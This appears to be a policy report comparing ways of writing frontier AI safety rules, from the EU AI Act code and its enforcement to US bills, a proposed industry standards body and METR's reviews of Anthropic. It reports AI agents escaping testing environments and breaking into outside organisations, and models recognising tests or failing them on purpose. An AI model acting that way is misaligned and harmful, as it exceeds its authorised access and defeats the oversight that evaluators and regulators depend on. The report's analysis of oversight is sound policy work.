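The chairs finished the code within a year, while JTC 21 was still working on the standards more than three years after the Commission's first request. A chair who had heard both sides of an argument could settle it by writing the next draft. Meta's refusal to sign meant only that the code had one fewer signatory. On a consensus committee, a few companies with the same objections might have delayed the text.

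The standards were also much more work than the code. They have to cover products as different as medical devices and hiring software, in enough detail that someone can test a product against them. The code's chairs were writing for a handful of very large developers, and they saved time by letting each developer define acceptable risk. An independent chair who had to set a numerical limit on risk might have been as slow as the standards committee.

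The two groups also faced different consequences if drafting ran late. Developers would still have had legal duties from August 2025 without a code, and less idea of how to meet them, while companies with high-risk systems got more time when standards weren't ready. So the comparison can't show that independent drafting caused the whole difference in speed. It does suggest that a government can give the drafting to people outside the industry and still keep the industry's cooperation, provided the duties start on time.

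The chairs still depended on that cooperation. They could ignore one company, but if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused to sign, the code would have had little practical value. Independent drafters can therefore go beyond what the most reluctant company will accept, but probably not far beyond what most large companies will accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It intends to begin with technical discussions and use these powers when those are not enough, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

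The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler thinks the requests show that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Office is starting to judge even companies that rejected the code by what it requires.

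The Commission asked the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

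The Office faced a harder case that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November it had sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

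The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as the first test of that question. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has arguably gone beyond research. But if the lawyers are right, better drafting of the code would not have helped, because legislators wrote the exemption into the Act itself.

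The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Responsible Care had the same weakness, but the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. The office can easily check whether a developer reported a breach within five days, but it will need enough skilled testers to check whether a model is as safe as its developer reports.

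## American proposals for who writes AI safety rules

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In 2026, companies, legislators and White House officials proposed very different ways of writing American rules for frontier AI, while a few states regulated developers on their own.

### State laws that hold companies to their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill that would override all three.

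Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation" requires official approval of a company's rules, but the California law does not. The state has a clear case against a company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then releases one untested, but a weak case if the company promised to test only "where appropriate". A company can also change a strict promise, as long as it publishes its reasons. The law therefore makes promises easier to enforce, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

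### How FINRA works

Several proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Such an organisation, run or funded by its industry, writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA. FINRA drafts the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, publishes most of them for comment and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, whereas FERC can only send a power-grid standard back to NERC. FINRA's staff inspect the firms, whose fees pay for most of the work. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, but if it loses an appeal against expulsion, it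 can no longer deal with the public.

A broker can't stay in business if it withholds its fees from FINRA or looks for a more lenient regulator. FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them and keep operating. A body funded equally by three AI companies would lose a third of its income if one left.

### Hassabis's proposal and the White House version

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes the plan. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it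 would be required for releasing a model in the United States.

Until that second stage, a company that disliked the results could release its model anyway. The proposal also left open how to fund the body and whether companies could refuse it access. And a review before release comes too late for some risks, because a model can do harm during testing, as when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face from a testing environment.

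Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved. Public reports did not make clear who would draft the standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Even if President Trump had signed it, the order would have been a weaker legal basis than the statute behind FINRA, because the next president could have revoked it.

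### The companies' own Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. They had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

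A proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports that Stan summarises did not describe any enforcement powers.

The companies modeled their body on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but left out a government supervisor like the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Nobody outside the companies' body could reject a weak standard, whereas a federal supervisor presumably could have under Hassabis's plan. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, is a closer comparison, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulates its members.

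The main argument for the Standards Authority is that it could start work within months, while Congress is still debating. It might also solve a coordination problem. If Google delayed a model for a month of extra tests, it would risk losing customers to OpenAI, but the two companies might accept the delay if both had to wait.

That argument also explains why competitors might object. A group of large companies that sets tests for everyone can choose ones that smaller rivals can't afford, and ASME's volunteers once used the boiler code against a competitor. Meta, which competes with all three founders, did not support the plan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Zuckerberg may have been worried about competition, but Meta had also refused to sign the European code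 of practice, so it may simply dislike outside rules.

### Constitutional limits on private power

If Congress wanted to make a private body's AI standards compulsory, it would have to respect limits that courts have developed since the 1930s. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours for the rest. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies setting the rules might have interests opposed to their competitors'. In 1940 it upheld a later law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

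A more recent test began in 2020, when Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for racehorses under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court struck this down in November 2022 because the Commission could not change a rule on policy grounds alone. Congress gave the Commission that power a few weeks later, and appeals courts then accepted the arrangement for writing rules. They disagreed about whether the private authority could also enforce the rules, and the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in 2025.

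FINRA has also faced a legal challenge to its enforcement powers. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

A private AI body could therefore probably draft binding standards and test models against them, provided an agency could change the standards. But if the private body could block a release on its own authority, the developer would have a strong case in court. Companies can ignore the Standards Authority, which is the only reason it avoids this problem.

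### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the government the main role in drafting safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules through notice and comment. The first set, due within 180 days of enactment, would include minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and for licensing independent verification organisations.

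The duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years must publish and follow a framework. It must hire an auditor every year to check whether it did.
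- A company that has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over three years must also retain a licensed verification organisation.

The annual auditor checks whether a company kept its promises. The verification organisation fills the main gap in the state laws by judging whether those promises were good enough. Its review also covers models that a company uses only internally, which Hassabis's pre-release tests might miss.

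But the agency would not write most of the technical tests. To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would decide whether every part is adequate. Companies would keep drafting their own frameworks, which would have to explain how they use "widely-accepted" industry approaches. If the Standards Authority's tests became widely accepted, they could gain some legal weight through that requirement without the agency formally adopting them.

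The bill's weakest point is its definition of acceptable risk. A company's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a company values a model's benefits at $60 billion. It could argue that a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is acceptable, because the expected loss is $50 billion. If the verifier valued the benefits at $40 billion, the same model would fail. The under secretary could limit the dispute by setting rules for these assessments, but without such rules the test would be hard to enforce and might allow enormous risks.

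The reporting duties are much easier to enforce. A verification organisation must report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has a week to judge whether that is enough. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in can also sue, which helps if the federal government loses interest.

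If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A company that defies an order can face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

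Even with the 180-day deadlines, the first assessment could come roughly two years after enactment. The largest companies don't have to retain a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client, and the first report might come six months after that. This estimate assumes the agency issues a licence on the day its rules are due. If the agency missed that deadline, verification would start even later, and there would be no automatic standard like the one Congress wrote for coke ovens.

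The bill also lets the under secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the agency would need a new law to cover them.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Congress would have to pass another law to change anything important.

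Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

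The court would owe no deference to the Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make an order harder to get than it is under existing law.

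There is a reasonable argument for involving a court first. An administration that can stop a model on its own finding can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim acknowledges that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. But a court can also guard against abuse after the government acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop the model first and then has to defend the order. If a model were about to help someone release a pathogen, waiting through a few weeks of litigation could be dangerous.

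The ban on new standards is harder to defend. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help by the following year. A company that expects such rapid change has little reason to freeze the rules. But the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

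Anthropic's account of the draft has changed. In October a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his staff had gone further than intended, and that he had not read the text himself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he also called the wording on state laws too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He did not disown the draft's provisions on unlicensed evaluators or its limits on the Commerce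 Department.

| Design | Who drafts | Who approves | Who checks | Who pays | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, such as SB 53 | Each developer, for itself | Nobody | State officials | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Hassabis's plan | Standards body | Federal supervisor, on the FINRA model | The body, before release | Undecided, probably industry | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
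| White House version | FINRA-style body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Draft order stalled |
| Standards Authority | Body founded by three companies | Nobody outside it | Auditors it certifies | Probably industry | No announced powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Agency sets minimum rules; developers write frameworks; verifiers write tests | Commerce under secretary | Annual auditors and licensed verifiers | Developers hire both | Daily fines and emergency orders |
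| Anthropic's draft | Congress, with no further standards from the agency | Nobody | Registered evaluators | Developers may pay | A court can block a model in narrow cases |

### Evaluators that developers pay

Both bills let developers pay the people who check them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for its annual auditors. The Act leaves the details for verification organisations to the under secretary's conflict-of-interest rules.

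An evaluator paid a flat fee earns nothing extra for passing a model, but it may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Developers might also quietly try several evaluators and publish only the best result. If five honest evaluators each had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that tried all five would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵).

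The FRONTIER Act makes this harder because each verifier's report goes straight to the government. The under secretary can order another assessment to check the findings, and can take away the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out not to be safe enough. But the bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would not have the financial reason to be strict that boiler insurers have. Without immunity, though, there might be no AI verifiers, since few organisations could afford even one billion-dollar claim.

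Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and separate three jobs: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Under their proposal, AI companies could pay for the tools, but their money should not influence the definitions. They compare evaluators funded by companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

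They are right to treat the definitions as the most sensitive part, because a lenient definition lets every evaluator, not just a lenient one, honestly approve dangerous models. EPA's test methods for woodstoves caused this kind of problem. FINRA has another safeguard, a board on which public members outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the public members' interests can shift over time.

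However, the companies would still have influence even if their money were excluded. The same article acknowledges that the people who can test frontier models increasingly work for private companies, and that outsiders now need a company's permission for access to each release. A neutral committee with no access to the models would have to take the developers' word for what a test could detect.

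The ban on company money may also be stricter than necessary. A compulsory fee gives a company much less influence than a contract does, because the company must pay it whatever the result and can't take the money elsewhere. Congress could fund standard-writing with such a fee. The choice of evaluator matters as much as the source of the money, and both bills let the developer choose, though the FRONTIER Act requires a licensed organisation.

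### Who should have the last word

In September 2026 a coalition of 20 advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The groups cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that states could add to.

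The FRONTIER Act at least partly meets the first request, because the under secretary sets minimum requirements and licenses the verifiers. It comes close to meeting the second but not the third, because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would not affect child-protection laws or many rules on how people use AI. An earlier version in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

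Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state laws. That would save companies work, as single standards did for boiler and woodstove makers. But the threat of separate state rules put pressure on the woodstove committee, and Congress would remove that threat if it overrode state laws before the federal rules existed. It would be safer to let each state duty lapse only when a federal one at least as strict takes effect.

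Others worry that strict rules would entrench the largest companies. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than large companies. This objection applies more strongly to a single test required of every developer than to the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI.

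None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill and disagreed about how far it should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). In December Amodei said he would personally join the lobbying in Congress and the states in the coming months.

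## Testing the conditions on a frontier AI rule

The FRONTIER Act would give an agency 180 days to write minimum requirements for AI developers' safety frameworks. Suppose Congress passed the bill and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security wanted a committee to negotiate those requirements under the 1990 Act. The bill requires notice and comment, but an agency can negotiate a proposal before publishing it.

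### The seven factors

The agency would first have to consider the seven factors in the 1990 Act.

1. Need for a rule. This is easy to show. State laws let companies decide for themselves what is safe enough, and AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers.
2. A limited number of identifiable interests. The rule would cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so there are few developers to seat. But an AI catastrophe could hurt anyone, and a committee can't seat everyone.
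3. A balanced committee that negotiates in good faith. This is probably achievable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside their companies go rogue, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents.
4. Consensus within a fixed period. The members could probably agree on how to report incidents, but probably not on when a company must stop using a model.
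5. No unreasonable delay. The first 30 days would go on public comments about the committee's membership. If the agency also allowed 30 days for comments on the proposed rule and 30 to answer them, it would have 90 days left to set up an office, choose the members and bargain. Even the quick negotiation over Chicago's drawbridges took 179 days.
6. Adequate resources. The bill introduced in the House of Representatives creates the under secretary in its list of definitions, and its registration fees may only cover the cost of registration. It authorises no budget for the office.
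7. Using the committee's consensus. The agency could promise this, but it should first announce the minimum it will accept, as Schuck recommended.

The delay alone is a good reason not to negotiate the first version. The agency could write that version itself and negotiate the revision, since the bill requires a review at least once a year. The existing rule would stay in force if the talks failed, so it would need to be strict to give developers a reason to offer something in return for changes.

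### Who would sit on the committee

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers should have real input into standards because they have the deepest expertise, but that "input is different from authorship". Developers would hold seven of the 25 seats on the following committee, fewer than the one-third that ANSI has traditionally allowed a single interest on safety committees.

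| Interest | Seats | Possible members |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and one smaller company |
| Outside evaluators | 3 | METR, a biosecurity laboratory and a cybersecurity testing company |
| Independent scientists | 4 | Specialists in measurement, biological weapons, computer security and loss of control |
| Public-interest groups | 3 | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Consumer Federation of America |
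| Workers | 1 | AFL-CIO |
| Likely targets of an attack | 2 | A hospital association and NERC |
| Insurers | 1 | A company that insures against cyberattacks |
| States | 2 | The attorneys general of California and New York |
| Federal government | 2 | The under secretary's office and CAISI |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models and develops voluntary standards.

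Evaluators have their own seats because they need developers' permission to do their work and so could be reluctant to offend them. The scientists should have no financial stake in an AI company. The agency should also pay the scientists and public-interest groups that can't afford to attend, or the committee could become as lopsided as API's committee on fatigue.

Under the default rule of unanimity, Meta could block a text that every other developer accepted. If the committee instead agreed that 20 votes are enough, no single company could block a draft, but six together could, and the 18 other members would still need the support of two developers. But the members must agree to this change themselves, and a company that expects to object later has no reason to give up its veto. The agency should therefore discuss the voting rule with candidates before it appoints anyone.

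### Where agreement would probably fail

Developers would probably accept strict rules on protecting their models from theft, since they don't want rivals to steal them either. They would be more likely to resist limits that someone else chooses. The bill requires each developer to explain the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", so the company initially chooses its own thresholds. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, praises the bill for using the industry's specialists. ARI wants the government to set the standard and examine the companies itself.

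The hardest issue would probably be how companies use models internally before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for writing a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A company uses its newest models to build the next ones, so a limit on internal use could hurt it more than a short product delay would.

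A company would also hesitate to explain how it automates its research in front of six competitors. It could do so in private meetings with the agency, but the public-interest groups would have the same complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory made about the European workshops. The most likely compromise is a detailed rule on what companies must report and a vague rule on when they must stop.

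### The government's power to act without an agreement

The agency currently has no such rule. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's emergency orders would not make up for a weak rule, because the Secretary of Commerce could issue one only when a catastrophe was imminent. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary*, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

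ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, companies have a reason to want a written rule, as woodstove makers did when states threatened to adopt different limits. But a threat without stated criteria does little to improve safety frameworks, because a developer can't tell which improvements would get its model approved.

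A credible threat also requires officials who know enough to write a rule themselves. A June draft of the bill would have written CAISI into law and had it certify outside verifiers, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July version dropped all of this and gave the work to the under secretary. Around the same time, CAISI lost two prominent staff members, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

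Government testers would also need reliable access to the models. Outside evaluators still need each company's permission and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. An under secretary with few testers and no right of access would have to rely on developers' own figures, much as the coke-oven committee relied on the steel industry's.

### What METR could and could not verify

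METR's work with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what outsiders can learn about a frontier developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. An outsider can therefore find weak arguments and get them changed, at least when the company cooperates.

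In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

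METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it didn't use it or redact anything. Even this limited access mattered, because the internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much wider access. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

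METR published two further reports on 5 November, after seeing extensive private data on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. An inspector has little to enforce if a company can change the threshold and also decides whether a model has crossed it.

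The other November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which redactions mattered. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

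A regulator could check METR's interpretation without giving Anthropic's secrets to its rivals. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting licensed verifiers see unredacted material and giving the under secretary unredacted copies of developers' published reports. However, a developer could restrict its annual auditor's note-taking or forbid the auditor to copy documents, which would make the auditor's work harder to check.

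### Measuring a danger before it causes harm

The tests are also becoming too easy to measure what models can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure their abilities.

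It is even harder to measure what a model is inclined to do. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

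Even a test run honestly has statistical limits. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If people used it a million times a day in similar situations, it could misbehave about 3,000 of those times. A rule against "unsafe" models would leave the company and the inspector to argue about what 1,000 good results prove.

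Counts of near misses can partly replace injury statistics, as RP 754's leak counts do for refineries. In July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth that the first search missed. The company found it while preparing records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

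All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of this mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that letter. So people who agree that an incident happened may still disagree about what it shows. The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Penalising companies for each incident would therefore reward careless searches. A rule should instead require a thorough search and penalise companies that conceal what they find.

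Some safeguards are much easier to check than a model's intentions. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses of a model. A rule could require developers to send each filter a set of known dangerous requests every day and log the results. An inspector could check that log as easily as an OSHA inspector can count anchor bolts.

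### One requirement in two versions

Suppose the committee has to write a requirement for models that could carry out cyberattacks. The weak version below follows the FRONTIER Act's list of what frameworks must cover, though the under secretary could add stricter rules. The strong version borrows ARI's ideas of thresholds based on test results, evaluators assigned by the government, and levels of protection that can't fall.

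| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The developer shall describe the risk thresholds it uses. | A model crosses the threshold if it completes any simulated break-in on the agency's list in ten attempts. |
| Timing | The developer shall test each model before release, where appropriate. | The developer shall test each model before release and before using it in its own research. |
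| Tester | The developer shall explain how it uses third parties. | An evaluator assigned by the agency shall repeat one-fifth of the tests. |
| Consequence | The developer shall consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. | If a model crosses the threshold, the developer shall not use or release it until the evaluator confirms that the required safeguards work. |
| Records | The developer shall publish a summary, with redactions. | The developer shall also send the agency the full results within five working days. |
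| Revision | The developer shall review its framework each year and update it if it considers this appropriate. | The agency shall update the list every six months without reducing the level of protection. |

Under the weak threshold, a company could comply by promising to act only if a model could shut down the whole national grid. The strong threshold gives the inspector a result to check. The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt and seeming safe, but only about an 11% chance of failing all ten.

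The weak timing clause has the same loophole as a promise under California's law to test "where appropriate", and it doesn't cover internal use. The strong clause closes both gaps, so developers would probably oppose it most strongly.

Repeating a fifth of the tests costs much less than repeating all of them, and the developer can't know which results the evaluator will check. The agency assigns the evaluator so that the developer can't choose a lenient one. A company could obey the weak clause by explaining that it rarely uses third parties.

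A developer could satisfy "consider the results" by holding a meeting. The strong clause requires working safeguards but doesn't ban the model, because a model that can break into a simulated network may be safe to release with good filters and monitoring. The clause would still sometimes delay a harmless model. Cruder tests would delay more developers, so they would have a reason to help build better ones.

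The agency needs the full results so that a developer can't show only its best run. But it shouldn't publish the exact tasks, or developers could train their models to recognise them and fail on purpose. It could publish the type and difficulty of each task instead, so that companies know what the law requires.

The weak revision clause leaves updates to the developer. The strong clause would need Congress to act, because notice-and-comment rulemaking would often take longer than six months. Congress could allow a faster procedure for replacing tasks while keeping the full procedure for any change to the required level of protection.

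The strong version would require more than developers do now, though leading companies already test for cyber capabilities. A strong version for loss of control would be much harder to write, because nobody knows which tasks belong on the list. For that risk, the committee could adopt ARI's proposal that a developer stop while experts dispute whether a safeguard is good enough.

### Where older industries are a poor guide

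Small industries with similar companies tend to regulate themselves better, and frontier AI has very few companies. But these companies compete directly, and Anthropic's redactions show how competition limits what they will share. Nuclear operators could share their mistakes without losing customers because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories.

Having so few companies does make government supervision easier. ARI would model it partly on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Ten examiners at each of the seven developers on the committee would take only 70 people, though that is nearly twice the number in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began.

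AI also changes much faster than boilers did. Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6, but by June METR was comparing Mythos 5 with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. If a company released a new leading model every four months, it would release five in the 21.7 months that NERC took on average to write a standard, and three between yearly reviews. A rule that sets the level of protection can last longer than one that names a test, just as California's safety factor for new boilers could apply to different designs.

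The lack of injury statistics is harder to overcome. Boiler insurers could learn from many accidents and charge more to insure a dangerous boiler. An AI committee would have to set limits using near misses, imperfect tests and expert judgement. A developer that opposed a limit could point out that no catastrophe had happened yet, and the other members would have to persuade or outvote it before one did.
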